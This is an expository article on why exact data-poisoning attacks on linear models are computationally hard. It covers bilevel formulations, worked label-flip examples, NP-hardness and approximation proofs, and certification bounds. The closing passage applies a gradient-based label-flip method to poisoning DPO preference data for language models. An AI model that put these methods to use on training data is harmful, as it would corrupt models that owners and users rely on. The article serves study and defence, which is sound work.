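# Computing data-poisoning attacks on linear models: why exact attacks are hard and what is used instead

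## What an attacker of a linear model has to compute

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model. The owner trains on them without noticing, and the finished model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Spam filters were an early target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how an attacker can put many words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter will learn as spam, so that it later classifies legitimate mail as spam too.

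An attacker of a linear model must first compute which of hundreds or thousands of training examples to change. Linear models are useful for studying this problem because they are among the simplest models in common use and are easy to train, so any remaining difficulty must lie in choosing the changes.

### Linear models and their training

A linear model takes an example as a list of numbers x, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Linear regression outputs the score itself, such as a predicted price. A linear classifier outputs only the sign of the score, +1 or −1, which might mean approving or refusing a loan. With two features, the points where the score is zero form a straight line, and the classifier gives a different label on each side of it.

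Training means choosing w and b to minimize the total loss over the training examples. The loss measures how poorly an example's score s matches its label y. The table gives the usual losses and their values for an example labeled +1 when its score is 3 (right sign, well above zero) and when it is −1 (wrong sign).

| Loss | Formula | Score 3 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (y − s)² | 4 | 4 |
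| Hinge | max(0, 1 − ys) | 0 | 2 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−ys)) | 0.05 | 1.31 |

Linear regression uses squared loss, which can also train a classifier if the labels are +1 and −1. For an example labeled +1, squared loss is the same at a score of 3 as at a score of −1, so examples that the model already classifies correctly still influence its weights. Hinge loss with a penalty on large weights gives the linear support vector machine (SVM), a frequent target in the early poisoning literature. Logistic loss gives logistic regression.

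All of these losses are convex, so a search that steadily lowers the loss cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Standard software therefore trains the model quickly and, for practical purposes, exactly.

### What the attacker may change, and what counts as success

The attacker can flip the label of an existing training point without changing its features, insert new points, or remove existing ones. Surveys classify poisoning attacks in slightly different ways. For example, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) separates attacks that alter only labels from attacks that alter only features, and puts wholly fabricated samples in another class. What follows is mostly about label flips, partly because they make a clean mathematical problem and partly because they are plausible. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta,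 Prabhu et al., 2025) notes that features can be difficult to tamper with, whereas label errors are common even without an attack, especially when the labels come from outside sources.

In regression the labels are real numbers, so the attacker shifts them instead of flipping them. In one experiment in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), an attacker of a linear regression can change 50 labels in a diabetes dataset by up to 0.5 each.

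An attacker may want to raise the model's overall error (an indiscriminate attack) or to change its prediction on one chosen point, ideally with little effect on anything else (a targeted attack). Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the lender's training data so that the model approves their application.

Either aim can take two forms. The attacker may want to do the most damage within a budget, which limits the number or total cost of changes, or to reach a fixed result with the fewest changes. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) mostly studies damage within a budget, but it also examines how many labels an attacker must flip before an SVM does no better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues study the fewest flips needed to change one prediction.

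A fast exact method for deciding whether at most k flips suffice for the result, for any budget k, would also give a fast exact method for finding the fewest changes. If k flips suffice, so do k + 1, so the attacker can find the smallest sufficient budget by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle budget and discarding the half of the range that cannot contain the answer. With 300 training points, this takes about nine rounds.

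### The attack as a problem with another problem inside it

Xiao and colleagues wrote the budgeted, indiscriminate attack as a bilevel problem, an optimization problem with another one inside it. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
(1)  maximize over z    Σ V(y, f_z(x)),  summed over the test examples (x, y) in T

(2)  where f_z is the f that minimizes
                        γ Σ V(y_i(1 − 2z_i), f(x_i)) + ‖f‖²,  summed over i = 1, …, n

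(3)  subject to         Σ c_i z_i ≤ C   and   z_i = 0 or 1 for every i
```

Line (1) expresses the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained classifier have a large loss on T, a set of test examples with their true labels. The list z has one entry for each of the n training points, and z_i = 1 means that the attacker flips the label of point i. V is the loss function, and f_z is the classifier trained on the data after these flips.

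Line (2) is the victim learner, the training procedure that runs on the poisoned data. Each training label is y_i(1 − 2z_i), which equals the original label y_i if z_i = 0 and the flipped label −y_i if z_i = 1. The learner minimizes its total loss on these labels plus a penalty ‖f‖² on large weights, and the constant γ sets how much the loss counts relative to the penalty.

Line (3) is the budget constraint. Flipping label i uses c_i of the budget, and the total may not exceed C. When every c_i is 1, the attacker may flip at most C labels. The last condition requires each label to be either flipped or left unchanged.

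Small edits to these lines produce the other attacks. For a targeted attack, T contains only the target point, with the label the attacker wants, and line (1) becomes a minimization. To find the fewest changes, the attacker minimizes the count Σ z_i and makes success at the target a constraint. For removal, the labels stay as they are and the factor (1 − z_i) multiplies the i-th loss, so that a removed point no longer contributes. Insertion changes the problem more, because the unknowns include the features of the new points, which can take any value in a continuous range.

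The nesting makes the problem awkward because evaluating line (1) for a given z requires first doing the training in line (2), and a different z gives a different classifier. Goldblum and colleagues observe that data poisoning in general has this bilevel form, including for neural networks, and that other poisoning methods amount to heuristics for the bilevel problem. The inner problem can be solved properly for linear models, but only approximately for neural networks.

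### Five points by hand

A toy case makes the search visible. Take five training points with one feature each:

x = (1, 2, 3, −1, −2), y = (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1).

The victim learner fits a line through the origin by least squares, with no penalty. Its only weight is the slope, Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i², which here is (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 − 2) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4) = 5/19. The target point is x = 4. Without poisoning, its score is 20/19, so the model labels it +1. The attacker wants the label −1, which requires a negative slope.

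With no flips the attack fails. There are five ways to flip one label:

| Point whose label flips | New slope | Score at x = 4 | Label at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 3/19 | 12/19 | +1 |
| x = 2 | 1/19 | 4/19 | +1 |
| x = 3 | −1/19 | −4/19 | −1 |
| x = −1 | 3/19 | 12/19 | +1 |
| x = −2 | 9/19 | 36/19 | +1 |

Flipping the third label is the only single flip that succeeds. It also does well as an indiscriminate attack, since the clean model misclassifies one of the five original points (x = −2) and the poisoned model misclassifies four.

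An attacker who can only remove points needs three removals to make the slope negative. Removing the first three points gives a slope of −1/5, while the best two removals only bring it down to zero. An attacker who can only insert points needs two if the new features must stay between −3 and 3. Two copies of x = 3 with label −1 give a slope of −1/37. If the attacker may choose any feature value, one new point at x = 6 with label −1 is enough. A flip is strong here because it combines a removal and an insertion, taking away a point's pull in one direction and adding the same pull in the other.

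The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on the learner. The learner-specific minimum is the fewest changes after which one specified victim learner produces the result the attacker wants. For least squares in the toy case, it is 1. Gupta and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that the victim will pick some linear classifier but not how. Their measure r, called hypothesis-space robustness here, is the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the target point the attacker's label. Classifiers in the toy case have no constant, so any classifier that gives −1 at x = 4 must also give −1 at 1, 2 and 3 and +1 at −1 and −2. That disagrees with four of the original labels, so r = 4. Least squares needs only one flip because it does not have to fit every label it trains on. A hardness result about one of these minimums does not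 automatically apply to the other.

### Counting the search

An attacker who can flip any of n labels has 2ⁿ possible sets of flips, counting the empty set, because each label can be flipped or left alone independently of the others. That is 32 sets for five labels and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

A budget reduces the number of possibilities. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) ways to flip exactly k labels out of n, and for an attacker who may flip at most k labels, the total is the sum of these counts from zero to k. Brute force is practical for tiny budgets. With 300 points there are 300 single flips, 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 triples, and a computer can train a small linear model that many times. Brute force becomes impractical when the budget grows along with the dataset.

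Xiao and colleagues tried to find the 20 label flips among 300 training points that would most damage an SVM, which meant checking over 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Even if each core had trained and tested a million SVMs every second, the search would have taken nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ years. Their approximate attack took about three seconds on a training set of that size, but without knowing the optimum they could not tell how much more damage was possible.

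A problem can have a fast solution even when brute force is slow. In the five-point example, the attacker doesn't need to try all 32 sets. Each flip lowers the numerator of the slope by 2x_i y_i regardless of the other flips, so it is enough to flip the labels with the largest x_i y_i first. An SVM has no such formula. One flip can move the boundary and change which other flips are worth making. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the attacker essentially has to evaluate every combination. That is a good reason to distrust simple shortcuts, but proving that no clever one exists requires complexity theory.

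### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can *check* the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, however long finding it takes. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone given such a list can check it pair by pair, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups.

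The poisoning question fits this form once it has a threshold: can fewer than κ label flips change the model's prediction for the target? For a linear learner, a computer can quickly check a proposed set of flips by counting them, training the victim model on the new labels and testing whether its prediction for the target has changed.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every instance of it would give one for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved it either way. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 percent in late November 2026.

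An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time, that is, time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate and stronger conjecture, said that a standard NP problem about logical formulas does, and it is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm in October 2026 and that a paper from Anthropic followed. The discovery does not help a poisoning attacker in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

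Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by using a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast way to turn any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B could then solve A quickly too, so B is at least as hard as A. Gupta and colleagues reduce a well-known hard graph problem to the question of whether r lies below a threshold, which makes that question NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard).

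Writing an attack as a bilevel problem does not prove that the attack is hard to compute. It shows only that a solver for all bilevel problems would also solve the attack, whereas a hardness proof must show that a solver for the attack would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Xiao and colleagues motivate their approximate attack by noting that even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard. That result applies to the family as a whole, and individual bilevel problems can still be easy, such as the five-point attack, which can be solved by hand in a minute.

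NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. It rules out a method that is fast on *all* instances, but not one that is fast on the instances that arise from a particular set of spam or loan data. Fortnow notes that, for NP problems in general, P and NP could differ even if existing solvers work well on the instances people care about. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), he treats a proof of NP-completeness as the point at which to start trying other approaches, since good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances.

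### Bounds when the exact answer is out of reach

One of those approaches is approximation. In the strict sense, an approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees, on every instance, an answer within a stated factor of the best one. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the classic example of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. If going directly between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A factor-2 approximation for label flipping would never use more than twice the smallest number of flips. A heuristic has no such guarantee. It may work very well on most datasets and poorly on some, and an attacker can't tell which has happened from its output alone.

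Even without a guarantee for every instance, one can still bound the minimum number of flips, r, for a single dataset. A working attack gives an upper bound: if 40 flips turn the target, the minimum is at most 40. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no set of flips below a stated size can work, so a certificate of 25 means that the minimum is at least 25. Gupta and colleagues compute both bounds for each target point.

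In the five-point example, flipping the first two labels gives a slope of (5 − 6)/19 = −1/19. That attack works, so the minimum number of flips is at most 2. The clean model classifies the target as +1, so the minimum is at least 1. Flipping only the third label also works, which lowers the upper bound to 1 and makes the minimum exactly 1. If an attacker had tried flipping only the first, second and fourth labels, one at a time, every attempt would have failed, but the lower bound would still be 1. Raising it to 2 would require showing that all five single flips fail.

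For a fixed poisoning budget, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible error, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For example, an attack that pushes the error to 30 percent shows that the worst possible error is at least 30 percent. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* compares the two bounds for label flips against a linear SVM on a small synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, but notes that exact answers are often intractable on larger problems. On those problems the bounds usually differ, and the gap alone does not show whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose.

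## Why finding the fewest label flips is NP-hard

For hypothesis-space robustness, r, no fast exact method exists unless P = NP. Gupta and colleagues define r as follows. The training points are x_1, …, x_m with labels y_1, …, y_m, and the attacker wants the target point x_t to receive the label y_t. A list of new labels y′_1, …, y′_m is a successful poisoning if some linear classifier f meets two conditions:

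```
f(x_i) = y′_i   for every i = 1, …, m
f(x_t) = y_t
```

Then r is the smallest number of places where a successful list differs from the original labels. Some authors instead use r − 1, the largest number of flips that cannot succeed.

This definition does not involve training, which makes r easier to handle than the bilevel problem. Choosing f fixes the new labels, which must match f's outputs on the training points. So r is the smallest number of original labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while labeling the target y_t. The attacker can therefore search over classifiers instead of sets of flips.

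Deciding whether r is below a threshold κ is a problem in NP. Given a proposed set of flips, a computer counts them and looks for weights that fit all the new labels and the target. Each label amounts to one linear inequality in the weights, so linear programming, a standard polynomial-time method for such systems, settles the question. (Gupta and colleagues name Gaussian elimination here, which solves equations and not inequalities, but their conclusion is right.)

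### From a graph to a training set

Gupta and colleagues start their hardness proof from the vertex cover problem. A graph consists of vertices and edges that join some pairs of vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. In a triangle, a single vertex leaves the opposite edge uncovered, but any two vertices cover all three edges, so the smallest cover has two vertices. Deciding whether a graph has a cover below a given size is NP-complete.

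The reduction turns a graph with n vertices into training points with n + 1 features, each 0 or 1. Vertex i becomes a point with a 1 only in position i, labeled −1. An edge between vertices i and j becomes a point with 1s only in positions i, j and n + 1, labeled +1. The target point has a 1 only in position n + 1, and the attacker wants it classified as −1. The table lists the training points for the triangle, and its last column gives their scores under a classifier used below.

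| Point | Features | Label | Score if all weights are 9 and b = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 | 17 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 | 17 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 | 17 |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 (wanted) | −1 |

We want r to equal the size of the smallest vertex cover, and we first show that it is no larger. Given any cover, we flip the labels of its vertex points to +1. We then give weight 3 to the positions of the vertices in the cover and weight −1 to all other positions, including the last, and set b = 0. Every vertex point now has the right sign for its current label. Every edge has at least one end in the cover, so its point scores at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and keeps the label +1. The target scores −1. So r is at most the size of the smallest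 cover, which is 2 for the triangle.

The other half has to show that fewer flips cannot work. Suppose that an edge point and the points for both of its ends all keep their labels. Gupta and colleagues infer that w_i and w_j are negative, because both vertex points have the label −1. The label wanted for the target makes w_(n+1) + b negative as well. The edge point's score, w_i + w_j + w_(n+1) + b, would then be negative, but its label +1 requires a score of at least zero. This contradiction would mean that every edge whose label is unchanged has a flipped vertex on at least one end. If the attacker flipped an edge point, flipping one of its ends instead takes no more flips. The flipped vertices would then form a cover.

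The inference about w_i and w_j is wrong. A vertex point's score is w_i + b, and its label requires this sum to be negative. That implies a negative w_i only if b is zero or positive. Setting every weight to 9 and b to −10 gives the scores in the table's last column. Every training point keeps its original label and the target receives −1, so r is 0, although the smallest cover of the triangle has two vertices.

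The same numbers work for any graph, because every vertex point scores −1 and every edge point scores 17. The printed reduction therefore turns every graph into an instance with r = 0, so computing r quickly would give no information about vertex covers. The gap is in the proof sketch that Gupta and colleagues posted in November 2025. Their appendix proves the lower and upper bounds on r but does not expand the sketch. The theorem is still true, and the proof is easy to fix.

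### Mending the proof

The origin, where every feature is 0, has the score b. Suppose we add n copies of the origin to the training data, all labeled +1. A classifier with b < 0 gets all n copies wrong, so it requires at least n flips, and every graph with n vertices has a cover of size at most n. For a classifier with b ≥ 0, the original argument is sound, because w_i + b < 0 implies w_i < 0.

The classifier built from a cover still works if its b is raised from 0 to 0.5, which gives the origin a positive score and leaves the other signs unchanged. So r now equals the size of the smallest cover. In the triangle with three copies of the origin, the classifier with b = −10 would require three flips, but flipping any two vertex points is enough, and r = 2.

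The clean data in this construction are linearly separable, because a linear classifier with weights of −1 on the vertex positions, 3 on the last position, and b = 0.5 fits every original label. Computing r is therefore NP-hard even for noiseless data, where the attacker needs flips only to move the target.

### A shorter proof through minimum disagreement

A second argument uses an older hardness result and needs no graph. The minimum disagreement of a dataset is the smallest number of labeled points that a linear classifier can get wrong. It is defined the same way as r, but without the condition on the target.

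We can add to any dataset one feature that is 0 on every training point and 1 on the target. The weight on this feature affects only the prediction for the target, and making it large and positive or large and negative can give the target either label. The condition on the target then requires no extra label flips, so r equals the minimum disagreement of the original dataset. A fast method for computing r would therefore also compute minimum disagreement.

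The reverse is also true. If we add m + 1 copies of the target, labeled y_t, to the m training points, a classifier that gets the target wrong makes at least m + 1 errors, while one that outputs y_t everywhere makes at most m. The best classifier must therefore get the target right, and it makes exactly r errors. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) also added copies of the test point to datasets, then ran a procedure on them that they assumed could minimize training error.

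Minimum disagreement has long been studied under several names. Theorists usually call a linear classifier a halfspace, after the region where it outputs +1. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) traces the problem's NP-hardness to Richard Karp's founding paper on NP-complete problems. *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) gives a reduction that works for every value of b and needs no repeated points.

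Applied to a graph, their reduction uses two blocks of n features. Vertex i becomes a point with a 1 in position i of both blocks, labeled +1. Each edge becomes two points labeled −1, one with its two 1s in the first block and one with them in the second. In the triangle, the edge between vertices 1 and 2 involves these four points:

```
vertex 1            (1,0,0 | 1,0,0)   +1
vertex 2            (0,1,0 | 0,1,0)   +1
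edge 1–2, first     (1,1,0 | 0,0,0)   −1
edge 1–2, second    (0,0,0 | 1,1,0)   −1
```

The two vertex points add up to (1,1,0 | 1,1,0), and so do the two edge points. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, whatever the weights and b are. A classifier cannot give both vertex points a score of at least zero and both edge points a negative score, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. Since this holds for every edge, the errors yield a vertex cover with no more vertices than there are errors. Conversely, given a cover, a classifier with weight −1 at the cover's positions in both blocks, weight 0 elsewhere and b = 0.5 misclassifies only the cover's vertex points. The minimum disagreement therefore equals the size of the smallest cover. Adding the extra feature for the target completes the proof that computing r is NP-hard.

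### Approximating r is hard as well

An attacker might accept a few times more flips than necessary. For vertex cover, this kind of approximation is easy to compute. An algorithm can go through the edges and add both ends of any edge that has neither end in the cover so far. Every cover must contain at least one vertex from each of these pairs, so the result is at most twice the minimum size.

No such guarantee is possible for minimum disagreement unless P = NP. The full reduction by Höffgen and colleagues starts from the hitting set problem, which generalizes vertex cover from pairs to sets of any size. The task is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates hitting set within any constant factor. The reduction preserves the size of the solution, so the same is true of minimum disagreement. Adding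 a feature for the target also preserves this size, so the result extends to r.

The corrected vertex-cover construction leads to the same conclusion for separable data. Each set becomes a point with a 1 for each of its members and a 1 in the last position. If the largest set has s members, replacing the weight 3 with s + 1 makes the earlier classifiers work for these points, and r equals the size of the smallest hitting set. So even when the clean data contain no noise, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set of flips within any constant factor of the smallest, unless P = NP.

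In *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995), Amaldi and Kann studied systems of linear relations in which some relations, like the condition on the target, are mandatory and the aim is to violate as few of the others as possible. They found that none of the NP-hard versions has a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP.

Stronger assumptions rule out factors that grow with the size n of the instance. Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk showed in *The Hardness of Approximate Optima in Lattices, Codes, and Systems* (1997) that if a polynomial-time algorithm achieved the factor 2^((log n)^(0.5−ε)) for some ε > 0, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is n raised to a fixed power of log n. Daniely credits them with ruling out the larger factor 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for minimum disagreement, assuming that NP-hard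 problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms. For a small ε, this factor eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n but stays below any fixed power of n.

Daniely himself proved, under an assumption about random systems of parity constraints, that no efficient algorithm can tell two kinds of dataset apart. In one kind, the best linear classifier gets at most a fraction 2^(−(log n)^(1−ε)) of the points wrong, which tends to zero as n grows. In the other, every linear classifier gets at least a fraction 1/2 − n^(−c) wrong, which is nearly half. The result holds for any positive ε and c. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random systems of parity constraints from ones that a single assignment mostly satisfies. Assumptions of this type are less secure than P ≠ NP, and Daniely notes that other researchers refuted an earlier, more general one that he and his coauthors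 had used.

### Errors and agreements are different things to approximate

Other results concern maximum agreement, the largest number of points that a linear classifier can get right. The classifier that maximizes agreement also minimizes errors, but a good approximation for one problem can be a bad approximation for the other. Suppose the best classifier gets 990 of 1,000 points right. A classifier that gets 980 right is only about 1 percent short of the maximum agreement, but it makes twice as many errors. Each error is a label the attacker must flip, so the attacker would flip 20 labels instead of 10.

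A classifier that always outputs +1 or one that always outputs −1 gets at least half of the points right, so the better of the two achieves at least half of the maximum agreement. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2018) review the hardness results that approached this factor of 1/2. Amaldi and Kann showed that it is NP-hard to approximate maximum agreement within a factor of 261/262. Later papers lowered the factor to 415/418 and then 84/85, and finally two groups independently lowered it to 1/2 + ε for every constant ε > 0.

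A factor such as 261/262 rules out only near-perfect agreement and does not by itself rule out a constant-factor approximation of the number of flips. The theorem by Feldman and colleagues implies much more about flips, because it applies even when all but a small fraction ε of the points fit a very simple linear classifier, one that checks whether certain features all have given values. For example, with ε = 0.01 and the extra feature for the target, an attacker may know that flipping 1 percent of the labels is enough, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always finds a successful set of at most 49 percent of them.

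### Few features or wide margins

All these proofs require the number of features, d, to grow with the dataset. When d is fixed, exact search takes polynomial time, and a simple method gives a guarantee that depends only on d. Suppose no linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the target the wanted label. Each label to be fitted is a linear inequality in d + 1 unknowns, so by Helly's theorem on convex sets, some group of at most d + 2 of these inequalities has no solution. Linear programming can find such a group. Any classifier that gives the target the wanted label must misclassify at least one training point in the group. The method sets aside all the training points in the group and repeats until some classifier fits the target and the remaining points.

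If this takes g rounds, r is at least g, because the groups share no training points. It is at most (d + 2)g, because the final classifier can be wrong only on the points set aside. With 16 features the two bounds differ by a factor of 18, and with 768 features by a factor of 770, which is probably too loose to be useful. A much better guarantee would be a new result, since Daniely gives the number of features as the best known approximation ratio for learning halfspaces.

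The problem is easier when the data lie far from the boundary. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, scale all points to length at most 1 and count a point as correct only if it lies on the right side of the boundary by a margin of at least γ. With typical settings, their algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate at margin 0.9γ is at most 1.1 times the lowest possible rate at margin γ, plus a small additive error. For Euclidean distance, the running time is 2^(O(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in the number of features and the inverse of the additive error, so the exponential factor depends only on the margin.

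This is consistent with the hardness results, because the instances they use have tiny margins. In the corrected vertex-cover construction, the length of the weight vector grows like √n, so the margin γ shrinks like 1/√n and the exponent 1/γ² grows like n.

### What r leaves out about the trained model

An attack has to change the classifier that the victim learner produces, while r requires only that *some* classifier suits the attacker. In the five-point example, where classifiers have no constant b, r is 4, but one flip is enough to change the least-squares model as the attacker wants. The changed model gets three of the five poisoned labels wrong.

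More generally, suppose that k flips turn the victim's model and that the model gets e of the poisoned labels wrong. It then disagrees with at most k + e of the *original* labels, so

```
r ≤ k + e,   or equivalently   k ≥ r − e.
```

In the five-point example, this inequality is 4 ≤ 1 + 3. If the trained model fits every poisoned label, e is 0 and the attacker needs at least r flips. So r is a lower bound on the learner-specific minimum for any learner that always fits its training labels. A hard-margin SVM permits no training errors, so it fits every poisoned label whenever the labels are separable. Least squares and the usual SVM with a penalty may misclassify some training points even when the data are separable.

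Allowing a constant b in the same example causes the opposite problem. Now r is only 1, because flipping the label at x = −1 makes all five labels +1, and a classifier that changes from +1 to −1 at x = 3.5 fits them and gives −1 at the target, x = 4. But many other classifiers fit these labels equally well, and least squares with a constant picks a flat line at height 1, which still labels the target +1. Flipping the label at x = 3 instead does work, since the least-squares score at the target is then −5/43. Gupta and colleagues also saw flips fail after retraining on real data. Flipping the labels chosen by their tool ROBUSTRANGE and retraining gave the wanted label for only 17 percent of targets on one dataset, though for nearly all on some others.

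On noisy data, r also includes flips that have nothing to do with the target. If the best linear classifier gets 100 training labels wrong, r is at least 100 for every target, even one that the victim's model already labels as the attacker wants. In the proof with the extra feature, all the flips are unrelated to the target, because the target can take either label without additional flips.

A defender can still use r to guarantee that a prediction is correct if the attacker altered few enough examples. Balcan and colleagues study such guarantees, assuming that the true labels follow some classifier in a known class. Suppose this is the class of linear classifiers, and the defender has a possibly poisoned dataset and predicts +1 for a test point. Here r is the fewest labels in the dataset that must be flipped for some linear classifier to fit them all and output −1 at the point. Every linear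 classifier that outputs −1 there therefore disagrees with at least r of the dataset's labels. The true classifier disagrees only with examples that the attacker altered. If the attacker altered fewer than r, the true label must be +1, whichever learner made the prediction.

Balcan and colleagues contrast this with guarantees that a prediction will merely stay the same, which a learner can satisfy by ignoring its data and always outputting −1. An attacker who wants +1 from that learner can never succeed, so finding its learner-specific minimum takes no computation, even on datasets for which computing r is NP-hard. A proof that poisoning a real victim learner is computationally hard must therefore account for how that learner chooses its classifier.

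## Why steering a particular trained model can be hard too

A bilevel problem can be easy, as the five-point example showed, so the bilevel form alone does not show that poisoning a given learner is hard. Attack papers still usually infer the difficulty of poisoning a fixed victim learner from that form, as Xiao and colleagues did for SVMs. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise attributes the appeal of heuristic attacks to the amount of computation bilevel optimization requires.

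### What bilevel hardness covers

In a bilevel linear program, a leader first picks some numbers. A follower then solves a linear program that depends on them, and the leader's linear objective depends on both sets of choices. Deciding whether the leader can reach a given objective value is NP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if the follower has a fixed number of variables or of constraints, according to results reviewed in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025). By contrast, the paper proves that the problem remains NP-complete even when the leader controls a single number between 0 and 1.

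Their proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. They design a follower that computes base-3 digits of the leader's number, one for each variable. As the number goes from 0 to 1, these digits take every pattern of 0s and 1s, so choosing one number amounts to choosing n truth values. The leader's best value is −1 if some pattern makes the formula true and 0 otherwise.

This works because Sugishita and Carvalho can give the follower any linear program. In a poisoning attack, the follower's task is fixed. It minimizes one particular loss on the training data. Logistic regression, for example, does not extract base-3 digits as their linear program does. A proof that poisoning logistic regression is hard therefore has to encode a hard problem in the training examples without changing the training procedure.

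Bilevel problems range from ones that sorting can solve to ones that are probably harder than anything in NP. When the leader and the follower both choose 0s and 1s, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a result by Jeroslow that Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) cite in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", and most theorists believe it is larger than NP. Label flips are also 0-or-1 choices, but the follower's reply to them is easy to compute, so the attacker's yes-or-no question is in NP (numerical precision aside).

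For logistic regression, the nesting can even be removed. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study an attacker who inserts points with fixed labels and chooses their features. With a squared penalty on the weights, the training objective has exactly one minimum, which is the only point where the gradient is zero. They therefore replace the inner problem with the equation "gradient = 0". The resulting single-level problem is still difficult, partly because it multiplies the unknown features by the unknown weights. If the attacker only flips labels, the features are known, so those products disappear and the equation becomes much simpler.

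### A label flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient

Take a training point with features x, label y and score s = w·x, leaving out the constant b. Its logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). For a point labeled +1, flipping the label changes the loss by

```
ln(1 + e^s) − ln(1 + e^(−s)) = s = w·x.
```

The two logarithms are curved functions of s, but their difference is linear. The gradient of w·x with respect to w is x for every w. In general, flipping a label y adds yx to the gradient. The table shows this for a point labeled +1 at the two scores used earlier.

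| Score | Gradient with label +1 | Gradient with label −1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05x | 0.95x | x |
| −1 | −0.73x | 0.27x | x |

The gradient formula that Moreira Costa and colleagues use shows the same fact, since the labels appear only in a linear term. Squared loss also has this property, since flipping a label changes the loss by 4ys. Hinge loss does not, because for a point labeled +1, a flip changes the loss by 2s when the score is between −1 and 1, but by s + 1 when the score is higher.

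Now suppose the attacker wants the trained weights to equal a chosen list w†. Let g(w†) be the gradient of the clean training objective at w†, including the penalty. After the attacker flips the labels of the points in a set F, training returns w† exactly when the new gradient there is zero:

```
g(w†) + Σ y_i x_i = 0,   summed over the points i in F.
```

The attacker knows g(w†) and all the vectors y_i x_i. To use the fewest flips, the attacker must find the smallest set of these vectors that adds up to −g(w†). This no longer requires retraining the model for every candidate set.

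Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derived this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. It makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, compared with a reference model, and does not need a separate model of human preferences.

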